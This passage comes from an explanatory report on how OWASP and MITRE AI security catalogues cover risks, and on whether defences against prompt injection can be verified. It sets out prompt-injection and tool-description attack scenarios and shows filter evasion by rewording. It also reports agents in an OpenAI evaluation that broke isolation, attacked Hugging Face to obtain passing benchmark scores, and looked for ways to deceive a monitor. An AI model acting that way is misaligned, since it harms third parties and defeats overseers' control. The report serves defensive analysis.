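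Whether a threat was excluded depended more on the policy than on the threat itself. One exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley removed cover for 39 of the 55 threats, and exclusions in policies for design professionals removed cover for 33. Together they account for 72 of the 91 excluded combinations. A company with such an exclusion could lose cover for most of the catalogue, even if it had protected itself well against particular entries.

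It could be unclear whether a cyber policy covers the invoice attack. The policy may cover "unauthorized access" to a computer system, but the criminal only sent an email, and the bank had authorised the assistant to read it. Leung and colleagues expect cyber insurance to remain the main cover for prompt injection, with AI policies adding cover for errors by the model or agent.

Leung and colleagues also considered what the security writer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, receives untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The invoice assistant does all three. None of the 26 items expressly covered or excluded this combination. They recommend removing one of the three abilities before looking for insurance, which for the bank could mean that the assistant drafts replies but can't send them.

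The study shows that researchers can use the catalogues to compare policies, but this doesn't mean insurers base their policies on OWASP's numbering. Public product descriptions use broader terms such as "AI Model Error". Leung and colleagues do report that insurers refer to the catalogues when assessing applicants, and give as examples AIUC-1, the pricing of a warranty from Armilla, and small-business insurance from HSB, part of Munich Re. OWASP published a list of risks in agent "skills" (add-ons that extend what an agent can do) in March 2026, but none of the products in the study had new wording to match it by the time of the paper.

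Insurance cover also does not follow the number of known incidents. In a companion study of 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026, the same group found none caused by model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real data change, although seven products covered it. Three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent risk. However, public incidents are a poor measure of insurance losses, because a model that slowly gets worse can cost a company money without anyone reporting an incident.

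## What the catalogues leave out

OWASP and MITRE both acknowledge limits to their AI catalogues. OWASP describes the 2026 LLM Top 10 as a guide to "the most critical security risks", so it omits lower-ranked risks by design. According to Invicti, OWASP also says that neither this list nor the agentic Top 10 is complete on its own. ATLAS has no fixed length, but MITRE bases it on "real-world attack observations and realistic demonstrations", which excludes plausible attacks that nobody has carried out or demonstrated.

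OWASP's older list, the web Top 10, raised the same problem. A 2020 paper asked whether it was comprehensive enough for writing secure code. OWASP itself called the list a bare minimum, but the question mattered because many readers did not look beyond it.

Researchers have since found gaps in the AI catalogues. Most of these researchers were also proposing their own catalogue, which gave them a reason to stress what the existing ones lacked.

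### Cisco's seven dimensions

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates the existing catalogues on seven dimensions. Its OWASP column covers both the LLM list and the agentic list.

| Dimension | ATLAS | OWASP | Cisco's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety (harmful or toxic material) | No | No | Yes |
| AI security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
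| Lifecycle, from collecting data to handling incidents | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Multiple agents and tools | No | Partial | Yes |
| Images, audio and video | No | No | Yes |
| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| All of these in one scheme | No | No | Yes |

Cisco's staff made these ratings themselves, and the appendix that explains them gives no rule for telling "partial" from "yes". Most of the dimensions also match the design principles of Cisco's own framework, so the framework's perfect score is to be expected.

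Some of the ratings look too harsh. OWASP gets a "no" for content safety in the table but "limited" coverage in the appendix. ATLAS gets a "no" for agents and tools, although MITRE had added techniques for AI agents that autumn. The appendix's narrower criticism, that ATLAS has gaps in its treatment of agent orchestration, is easier to defend. OWASP's rating for images and audio is out of date, because its 2026 edition put attacks hidden in them under prompt injection.

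Content safety is the clearest gap, although a security catalogue can reasonably leave some of it to others. Cisco lists 25 kinds of harmful content, including harassment, animal abuse and unauthorised financial advice. A bank still has to deal with such content, because its chatbot could give a customer sound investment advice that the bank has no licence to give. OWASP's misinformation entry wouldn't cover that, since the advice is correct. A manager who thinks the Top 10 covers "AI risk" in general could miss this problem.

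### Thirty-eight threats to one protocol

Another comparison examines a single technology, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in much more detail. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and it is a common way of connecting models to tools. Each tool's provider supplies a description in ordinary language, which the model uses to select a tool. An attacker who can change the description can steer the model without changing any code.

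Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, built a list of threats to MCP in four steps:

1. They went through the parts of the protocol and asked what an attacker could control, forge or exhaust at each point.
2. They compared the candidates with both OWASP lists, ATT&CK and earlier research on MCP.
3. They dropped every candidate for which they found no documented attack, either in a laboratory or in real use.
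4. They sorted the remaining 38 into five groups according to the kind of fix each needs.

The comparison rated the coverage of both OWASP lists as partial. It didn't include ATLAS, so its results can't show how many of the 38 items ATLAS misses.

Shen and colleagues say that three of their threats have "no OWASP analogue", including the "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after somebody has approved it. Yet in their own table they place all three under supply chain in both OWASP lists. Every one of the 38 threats appears under at least one entry in the 2025 LLM Top 10. OWASP's list does cover these subjects, but in little detail.

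The missing detail still matters to a developer. Suppose a bank approves a mail tool for its invoice assistant, and a month later the tool's provider rewrites the description so that the assistant copies every message to another address. Under the heading "supply chain", the bank would know to be careful about where its tools come from, and it was. It would need the more specific idea of a "rug pull" to know that it should check the tool again after approval.

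Some of the threats also fit badly where the table puts them. It lists a failure to keep different users' sessions apart under vector and embedding weaknesses, and an agent that gradually drifts from its goal under misinformation, where developers with those problems would be unlikely to look.

### The supplier that swaps the model

In a third comparison, published in *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a risk that neither catalogue covers fully. They reviewed 120 studies, selected from 2,316 database records, on language models that companies use over the internet instead of running themselves. Fifty of the studies were mainly about defences. They then rated how well seven groups of standards and frameworks, including ATLAS and the 2025 OWASP list, cover six security goals. Unlike Cisco, they give a rule for the ratings. A framework covers a goal if it lists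 concrete threats or requirements for it, and partly covers it if it deals with the goal only through general governance or a neighbouring category.

The catalogues leave out what Zhou and colleagues call service integrity. A service has it if its answers are statistically close to those of the model the customer contracted for and the bill equals the published price for the tokens used. OWASP's supply chain entry and the matching ATLAS technique deal with malicious components, such as a tampered model file. None of the seven groups requires that customers be able to check which model answered or how many tokens they paid for. Zhou and colleagues cite measurements showing that some commercial services deviate from the model they advertise.

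The bank might test the invoice assistant with a strong model and then buy access through a reseller that quietly serves a cheaper one. The test results would no longer apply, and nothing in either catalogue would have led the bank to check. Zhou and colleagues defined this goal because they thought other taxonomies lacked it, so they were likely to find a gap there, but their example is concrete enough to take seriously.

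The catalogues are ahead of the researchers on one subject, attacks that run up a victim's computing bill. OWASP and ATLAS both list them, but only five of the 120 studies deal with availability and cost, and none of the 50 defences does. Companies can still limit these bills with a spending cap, which is ordinary engineering that nobody would publish as research.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

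All three comparisons focus on attackers. Cisco's framework starts from 19 "attacker goals", though its content categories include hallucination. Shen and colleagues asked what an adversary could do at each point in the protocol, and Zhou and colleagues excluded false answers that no adversary had caused. An incident in July 2026 is a harder test for the catalogues because the AI agents that caused the harm were acting on their own.

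OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a flaw in a target program. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had started exchanging messages during the tests. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

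No outsider had told the agents to join the attack. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

The agents' motive is less certain than their actions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written before METR's report, reports OpenAI's account that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable".

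MITRE's ATLAS catalogue can describe part of this incident. Hugging Face suffered a break-in, and its security team could label the steps with ATT&CK or ATLAS numbers, whoever carried them out. OpenAI's problem was different, because ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems by adversaries and nobody had attacked OpenAI's agents. A team that used ATLAS to plan for the evaluation would have asked how an outsider might hijack the agents, and could have answered that question perfectly without foreseeing what the agents did.

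OpenAI could apply ATLAS to the incident by treating its own agents as the adversary. The AI system under attack would be a model that the agents believed would read their transcripts, and that they looked for ways to deceive, though METR understands that OpenAI had not set up this check. Labelling the incident this way would help with the report afterwards, and some ATLAS mitigations might also have helped, since limiting what an agent can reach works whatever its motive. But the matrix starts from an adversary who already has a goal, and OpenAI needed to know why its agents had adopted that goal.

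OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* fits better because it doesn't require an attacker. It is the previous edition's text for the risk now numbered LLM03, and it applies "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". It lists two common triggers, a model making something up and a prompt injection. Neither describes agents that understood their assignment and went beyond it, though the wording leaves room for other causes.

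The entry's advice suits simpler cases. OWASP's example is close to the invoice attack. An assistant only needs to summarise incoming mail, but its plugin can also send mail, and a malicious email makes the assistant forward sensitive information. OWASP suggests three fixes, each of which removes something the assistant doesn't need: a plugin that can only read mail, a login with read-only access, or a user who presses "send" on every draft.

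OpenAI's agents had fewer unneeded capabilities and permissions to remove. Their task was to attack software, so they needed hacking skills. According to METR, they could post messages using only the minimal permissions they needed to install software packages. OWASP also recommends human approval of risky actions, but that would be hard to provide when an experiment launches tens of thousands of agents. Its advice to enforce limits outside the model is more useful, because those limits don't rely on the agents' cooperation.

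**Rogue agents.** The closest match is ASI10, the last entry on OWASP's agentic list. It covers agents that act outside their guardrails or design because of a loss of control or emergent unsafe behaviour. OWASP published it seven months before the attack, so it had anticipated this type of problem. But the entry is so broad that it would cover both one agent that ignores a spending limit and 700 agents that organise a break-in lasting several days, which call for different precautions.

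The Hugging Face attack was unusual in scale, but METR has recorded dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such cases and investigate the "motives" behind the worst ones. The ASI10 label would help collect the cases, but somebody would still have to find the causes.

OWASP's incident data record how many incidents occurred but not what each one cost, so they can't show which failures were the most expensive. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the security vendor Mend.io nevertheless reads the data as showing that the most expensive failures have no attacker.

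### When the list decides what gets tested

A gap in an awareness document does little harm if people read it and then think about their own system, but more if they plan their work from the list. Infosecurity Magazine describes the LLM Top 10 as a tool to help professionals improve and prioritise their security, and many teams use it as a coverage checklist.

Suppose a bank has ten days to test an AI system and gives one to each entry in the OWASP Top 10. The eleventh risk gets no time, even if it is almost as serious as the tenth. Without the list, the testers might have given it half a day.

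The ten entries also cover very different numbers of threats. In the table by Shen and colleagues, supply chain contains ten of the 38 MCP threats, while vector and embedding weaknesses contains one. If the bank spent a day on each entry, a supply chain threat such as a rug pull would get under an hour, while the failure to separate users' sessions would get a whole day. A good tester would adjust such a crude plan, but a report with ten equal headings encourages it.

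A risk can also be overlooked once it is merged into a wider one. Real Python describes the 2025 edition as having dropped model theft, though it is now part of unbounded consumption. Some model theft has nothing to do with consumption, such as when an employee leaves with the model's files on a disk. A team that works from the ten titles could easily stop testing for model theft.

Adding a risk to the list doesn't guarantee that anyone will test for it, either. Shen and colleagues found that none of the five MCP security tools they examined covered indirect prompt injection, which falls under the first risk on OWASP's list. By their count, the five tools together cover only ten of the 38 categories. Tool makers presumably also consider what is easy to detect.

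### More lists, more overlap

OWASP and MITRE can reply that they fill gaps quickly. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 66 techniques in October 2025 and 84 a month later. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* lists 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques as of August 2026 (EC-Council's total of 170 presumably includes both kinds). The catalogue Cisco criticized over agents was therefore changing as Cisco wrote.

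This is a good reply for attacks that somebody has already demonstrated, but it is weaker for new ones because MITRE needs evidence before it can add an entry. Red teams shorten the wait when they find an attack before criminals do. The growth figures also can't show how much is missing, since nobody knows how many techniques exist.

OWASP has been slower. In December 2025, it said its agentic list followed "more than a year of research, review and refinement". MCP was just over a year old by then, so companies had spent most of that time connecting models to tools through it without an OWASP list for agents.

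OWASP usually fills a gap by publishing another document. It now has at least five lists of AI risks, covering language model applications, agents, machine learning, data security and agent skills. It also has the AI Exchange, the AISVS, a testing guide, a red-teaming guide and a vulnerability scoring system. In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is about enforcing limits on agents while they run. The same announcement promoted the crosswalk. People liked the Top 10 because it was short, but OWASP now has so many other documents that readers need an index to them.

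The lists also overlap. OWASP first distinguished them in the 2026 edition, with the LLM list covering models that work as components inside an application and the agentic list covering models that act, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions. But excessive agency, which concerns models with tools, is third on the LLM list. Invicti advises companies with anything close to an agent to use both lists. The agentic list would become more relevant to the bank's assistant if someone let it send its own drafts.

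A single threat can fall under several OWASP categories. Shen and colleagues put indirect prompt injection under both "prompt injection" and "data and model poisoning" in the LLM list, and under both "agent goal hijack" and "memory and context poisoning" in the agentic list. Two testers could report the same malicious email under different categories, and a manager might count it as two problems. Cisco's framework and MCP-38 fill some gaps, but they also add more names for the same attack.

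Mend.io, which sells software for finding AI components, advises companies to take inventory by asking three questions about each component instead of using a list: can it call tools, does it keep information between sessions, and what can it write to? The bank would find the invoice assistant's mail tool by asking the first question, and could then look up the entries that cover it. The same questions would have marked OpenAI's test agents as dangerous, though they wouldn't have predicted an attack on Hugging Face.

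## Whether the listed controls can be verified

Both catalogues list mitigations for prompt injection. OWASP calls its mitigations "actionable" in its description of the 2026 edition, and a developer can act on them, but an auditor needs controls that are also verifiable. A control is verifiable if it is stated so that an assessor can determine from evidence whether it is in place and whether it works. For several of the best-known defences against prompt injection, an assessor can determine whether the defence is in place but not whether it works.

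### Sorting the mitigations

OWASP opens its prevention advice for LLM01:2026 by admitting that no reliable way to prevent prompt injection exists today, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from HackerDNA, which sells security training. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's main recommendation is to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. OWASP also suggests checking for the "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted content and outside communication in one agent) before deployment. It still lists filtering, but *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the penetration testing company Citadelo (2026), says that filtering has moved down in priority.

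Most of the concrete advice on tools, such as narrow permissions and human approval, is in the entry on excessive agency. These measures also protect against prompt injection, because a successful injection does most of its damage through the assistant's tools.

ATLAS focuses more on the model and what surrounds its input. For AML.T0051, PromptRiskDB shows mitigations including telemetry logging, guardrails (which block harmful inputs) and guidelines, which it describes as instructions that a developer adds to every user prompt or to the system prompt.

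| Control | What an assessor can check | What has no agreed test |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool permissions (OWASP) | Whether the assistant's account can perform a forbidden action | Whether permitted actions can still cause harm |
| Human approval (OWASP) | Whether anything goes out without it | Whether the person would notice a bad message |
| Breaking up the lethal trifecta (OWASP) | Whether a known route to the outside is closed | Whether the assessor has found every route |
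| Telemetry logging (ATLAS) | Whether the logs record prompts and tool calls | Whether anyone would recognise a new attack in them |
| Guidelines (ATLAS) | Whether the instruction is in the prompt | Whether the model obeys it under attack |
| Input filters (OWASP and ATLAS) | Whether the filter is on, and which test inputs it blocks | How many other attacks it would miss |

Every control in the table is open to some doubt, but some more than others. An assessor can check the mail tool's permissions by signing in with the assistant's account and trying to send an invoice to an unapproved address. Whether the mail server refuses doesn't depend on the email's wording, so this test answers most of the bank's questions about the control.

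An assessor can check a guideline, such as an instruction to ignore commands in incoming email, by finding it in the system prompt. This takes a minute but shows almost nothing about whether the model will follow the instruction when an email contradicts it.

Adam Wilson argues in *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) that automated tests during the build stage can evaluate how well ATLAS's guidelines hold up against prompt injection. A developer could use such tests to compare two versions of an instruction and keep the better one. But the bank and its auditor would still have to agree on which attacks to send and how many failures to accept, because neither catalogue specifies these.

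### Why SQL injection was easier

The comparison with SQL injection, which Steve Wilson and others made when the OWASP list began, explains why the two kinds of control differ so much. Programs use SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting a visitor's text into a command. If the visitor types SQL, the database runs it.

The remedy is the parameterised query. The program first sends the database a command with a gap in it, then sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the gap. The database parses the command before it handles the text, so nothing the visitor types can change the command.

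Language models have no internal separation between data and instructions. They only predict the next token from the text they are given. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, one of its technical directors, which warns that comparing the two attacks is dangerous.

Researchers have tried to make models distinguish instructions from data. Some train models to prioritize the developer's instructions, some mark outside text as data, and some try to detect injections before the model acts on them. David C accepts that such techniques can make attacks harder, and says even putting outside text inside XML tags can help. But each adds the distinction to a technology that doesn't have it built in, and David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection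 the way developers can prevent SQL injection.

OWASP takes the same view. Its 2026 entry says there is no clean equivalent to a parameterised query, according to Respan, and Invicti quotes the resulting advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Two months before that edition came out, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a London trade conference (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

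An auditor who reads a program's code and finds that every query uses parameters learns something about all possible inputs, including those nobody has thought of yet. Testing a model's resistance to prompt injection only shows how it handles the inputs the auditor sent, so for the models companies use now, a claim of resistance rests on a sample of possible inputs. This doesn't rule out a future kind of model that could keep instructions and data apart.

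### What a perfect score is worth

Samples can mislead even when the result looks perfect. Suppose the bank improves its assistant and repeats its test with 200 malicious emails, and this time none succeeds. Suppose also that the tries are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success.

The chance of 200 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

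(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%.

Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer. The clean result therefore rules out, at the usual level of confidence, a success rate much above 1.5% per email, but not a rate of 1.5% itself.

That may sound low enough. But email is free, and an attacker can send 100 of them. At 1.5% per try, the chance that at least one succeeds is

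1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78.

So the bank could have a perfect test report and an assistant that a patient attacker would beat about 78% of the time. That figure is at the pessimistic end of the range consistent with the test result. If the true rate were 0.1%, the same attacker would succeed about 10% of the time, and the bank would probably have seen the same clean result, so it can't tell from the test which of these assistants it has.

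More testing narrows the range, but the bank would need about 5,840 tries without a success to conclude, with the same confidence, that an attacker with 100 tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding.

Assuming independence also understates the bank's risk, because it treats the attacker's emails as random draws from the same pool as the tester's. A real attacker can look at what failed, change it and try again, so the fiftieth email may be much better than the first. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 published defences they studied, many of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. A test with 200 fixed emails therefore can't put a limit on how often an adaptive attacker would succeed.

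The tester's choice of emails can also violate the independence assumption. If the 200 emails are 20 ideas, each worded ten ways, the bank has tested closer to 20 attacks than 200, and the true upper bound is higher than 1.5%.

Logging helps the bank somewhat against attackers who adapt. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal them early. This works only if they practise on the bank's own assistant. An attacker who can rent the same model and rehearse elsewhere may leave very little in the bank's logs.

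### A filter that cleared its benchmark

The June 2026 experiment in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) shows how much a fixed test can mislead. It examined which defence was responsible when a scanner stopped finding a problem. Most benchmarks give one total for the whole system, so a company can't tell what its score depends on.

Maiorano built four small targets that imitate an AI application:

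- one with no defences;
- one with a refusal filter, which turns away any request that matches one of eight patterns typical of known attacks;
- one with budget controls, namely a cap on the length of answers, a single permitted model and a limit of five requests per second;
- one with both, plus a login for the list of tools and a step that removes credentials and personal data from the text.

A scanner then sent each target 17 probes, which Maiorano had fixed before the first run. They covered five of the ten risks in OWASP's 2025 edition. The other five, such as supply chain and misinformation, arise in parts of a system that these simple targets don't have. The scanner counted findings, meaning observed cases of vulnerable behaviour, and one probe could produce several. For each target, all ten runs gave the same counts.

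| Risk (2025 edition) | No defences | Refusal filter | Budget controls | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **25** | **6** | **0** |

On these figures, a company could install the refusal filter, run the scanner and report that it had eliminated prompt injection.

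The budget column should worry that company. Budget controls don't examine what a request says, and Maiorano had predicted that injections would get through them. The count was zero because the scanner sent probes fast enough to trigger the limit of five requests per second, which kept many of them from reaching the part of the target they were meant to test. If the bank saw such a result and later raised the limit for a busy department, its injection problem would appear to return even though no injection control had changed.

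Maiorano next tried a larger set of 60 attack prompts and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one five times, with instructions to keep the attack's purpose but avoid its telltale words. This time, Maiorano measured the share of requests that the target blocked.

| Refusal filter | Original prompts blocked | Rewritten prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
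| System prompt leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| All five risks | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5 of 300 (2%) |

The target with all the defences did no better, because only its refusal filter could block this type of request.

The filter that removed every prompt injection finding in the first test stopped only 20% of a broader set of attacks, and 5% once they were reworded. The 20% matters more than the drop, which Maiorano emphasises, because the filter missed most of the attacks even in their original wording. The first test was easier because five of its six injection probes used a trick that also appears among the filter's own patterns, so the test and the defence came from much the same list of known attacks. A company that reports coverage on that basis is reporting what Maiorano calls "wording-coverage, not behaviour-coverage". David C had warned against this sort of filter six months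 earlier because an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways.

The drop is less certain than it looks. The numbers are small, and the reported p-value of 0.04 was calculated as if the 100 rewritten injections were independent, though they are five versions each of 20 prompts. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 rewrites by hand to see whether they kept the attack's purpose. Telling Gemini to avoid telltale words was also bound to hurt a filter that looks for them. Commercial filters often use trained classifiers instead of eight patterns, and the experiment doesn't estimate how well those classifiers would do.

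Two of Maiorano's other conclusions need more caution. One is that budget controls resist rewording, because their block rate showed "no drop". Once Maiorano slowed the requests to keep the rate limit from interfering, the budget target blocked 0% of both the originals and the rewrites, so its block rate could not have dropped. The test therefore doesn't show that a spending cap works regardless of wording, though that is a reasonable expectation.

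The other concerns a fifth target, with a real Gemini model behind the full set of defences. It blocked the same share of attacks as the filter alone, and Maiorano concludes that the model's safety training added nothing measurable in this set-up. But the test counted a refusal only if the reply contained one fixed phrase or the server returned an error code. If Gemini refused in other words, or ignored the planted command and carried out its original task, the test counted the attack as unblocked, so the safety training may have helped without affecting the figures.

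The results for excessive agency differed from those for the other risks. Its six findings remained under both the filter and the budget controls, and disappeared only with the full set of defences, which included a login for the list of tools. An assessor can check that login by requesting the list without a password, and rewording the request wouldn't help an outsider get past it.

### What OWASP's newer standards add

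One of OWASP's answers to the complaint that its lists can't be verified is the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), the AI counterpart of the ASVS. It fixes a weakness of the Top 10, because an application can fail an AISVS requirement and two assessors will at least ask the same question.

How much a pass proves depends on whether the requirement limits what the system can do or only calls for a safeguard. Suppose one requirement says that the account used by a bank's AI assistant must not be able to send mail to unapproved addresses, and another says that the application must screen incoming text for injected commands. If an assessor marks both as met, the bank knows that nobody can steal data by having the assistant email it to an unapproved address, but it doesn't know how well the screen catches injected commands.

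The second requirement could be made stricter by adding a test set and a pass rate. The assessor could then check it properly, but only against that set, and suppliers would soon tune their filters to it. Maiorano's filter would have passed such a requirement if the set had been the 17 probes. A verification standard can let assessors check whether any control is present, but it can't include a test of resistance because the field doesn't have one.

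OWASP's maturity framework for AI agents, released in June 2026, covers how an organisation governs its agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it is meant to close the gap between the agents that companies deploy and the governance those agents need. Governance leaves records, so an assessor could ask for a list of a bank's agents, the person responsible for each one and the date of the last review. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, these records don't show whether a particular agent can be fooled or what it would do next. A bank with excellent procedures can still have a misconfigured mail tool.

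The list of agents is still worth having. Mend.io argues that a company can't restrict the permissions of components it has never listed, and that few large companies have a list they could defend. An assessor who tests every agent on the bank's list will miss one that the marketing department set up on its own and didn't list.

The donated Agent Control Standard, which sets limits on running agents, comes closest to controls that an assessor can test. In OWASP's announcement, Steve Wilson describes the wider aim as enforceable controls on what AI systems can "access, decide and do".

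An auditor can test two of those three actions by instructing the agent to open a forbidden file or call a forbidden tool and seeing whether the rule stops it. The third, deciding, is harder to test because it happens inside the model, and an outside rule can apply only once a decision leads to a request that can be checked against the rule.

Enforcement also doesn't show that the bank chose the right rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, exchanged messages using only their permissions to install software. A tester could have found that those permissions complied with the written rule, because the gap was in what the rule allowed.

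### Limiting what a fooled model can reach

The most useful response to the verification problem is to stop relying on the model to resist attacks. If the bank assumes that an email will eventually take over its assistant, it can verify what the assistant could then do.

David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model, and passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger can't read the bank's invoices or send mail from its accounts, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either while it is reading a stranger's email. To test this, an assessor sends an email from outside and checks which tools the assistant can still call.

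Citadelo's example of an assistant that only needs to summarise email gives three more tests: whether the assistant can send a message at all, whether it can send one as somebody other than its user, and whether it can send one before the user has confirmed it. An assessor can answer each one yes or no from the mail system, without trying to manipulate the model with prompts.

For assistants that do need to act, OWASP's advice under excessive agency, as Respan summarises it, is to keep credentials in ordinary program code and to recheck each sensitive request against fixed rules at the moment of execution. These rules can compare a recipient with a list of approved addresses, or an amount with a limit. OWASP also recommends rechecking the intent behind the request, which is harder to verify because a forged request and a genuine one can look identical by that point.

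Few of these controls are new. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls such controls "established" and includes isolated environments and minimal access rights among them. Assessors have tested both on ordinary software for decades, so the bank can hire people who know how to test them.

Containment still leaves some things unchecked, including whether the assessor has found every route by which data can leave. The assessor can test each known route but has no test to show that none have been missed. According to HackerDNA, an agent can communicate externally by sending requests, writing files or displaying content that the user's software fetches from elsewhere. The bank might remove the assistant's mail tool and believe it had removed one part of the lethal trifecta, but a draft on an employee's screen could still load an image from an attacker's server and send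 data out in the image's address.

Harm from permitted actions is a bigger problem. Suppose the assistant can only write drafts, and an employee must approve every one. An email containing injected instructions could make it put the attacker's account number into a reply about a payment. A busy employee may then send that reply, even though the assistant stayed within its permissions and the approval step worked as designed.

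The bank can add another check outside the model. For instance, its payment system could compare every account number with the supplier's record, and an assessor could test that in a few minutes. For some tasks no such comparison exists. If the assistant summarises a long complaint and an injected sentence makes it leave out the threat of a lawsuit, no permission or address list will catch the omission. David C advises that systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.
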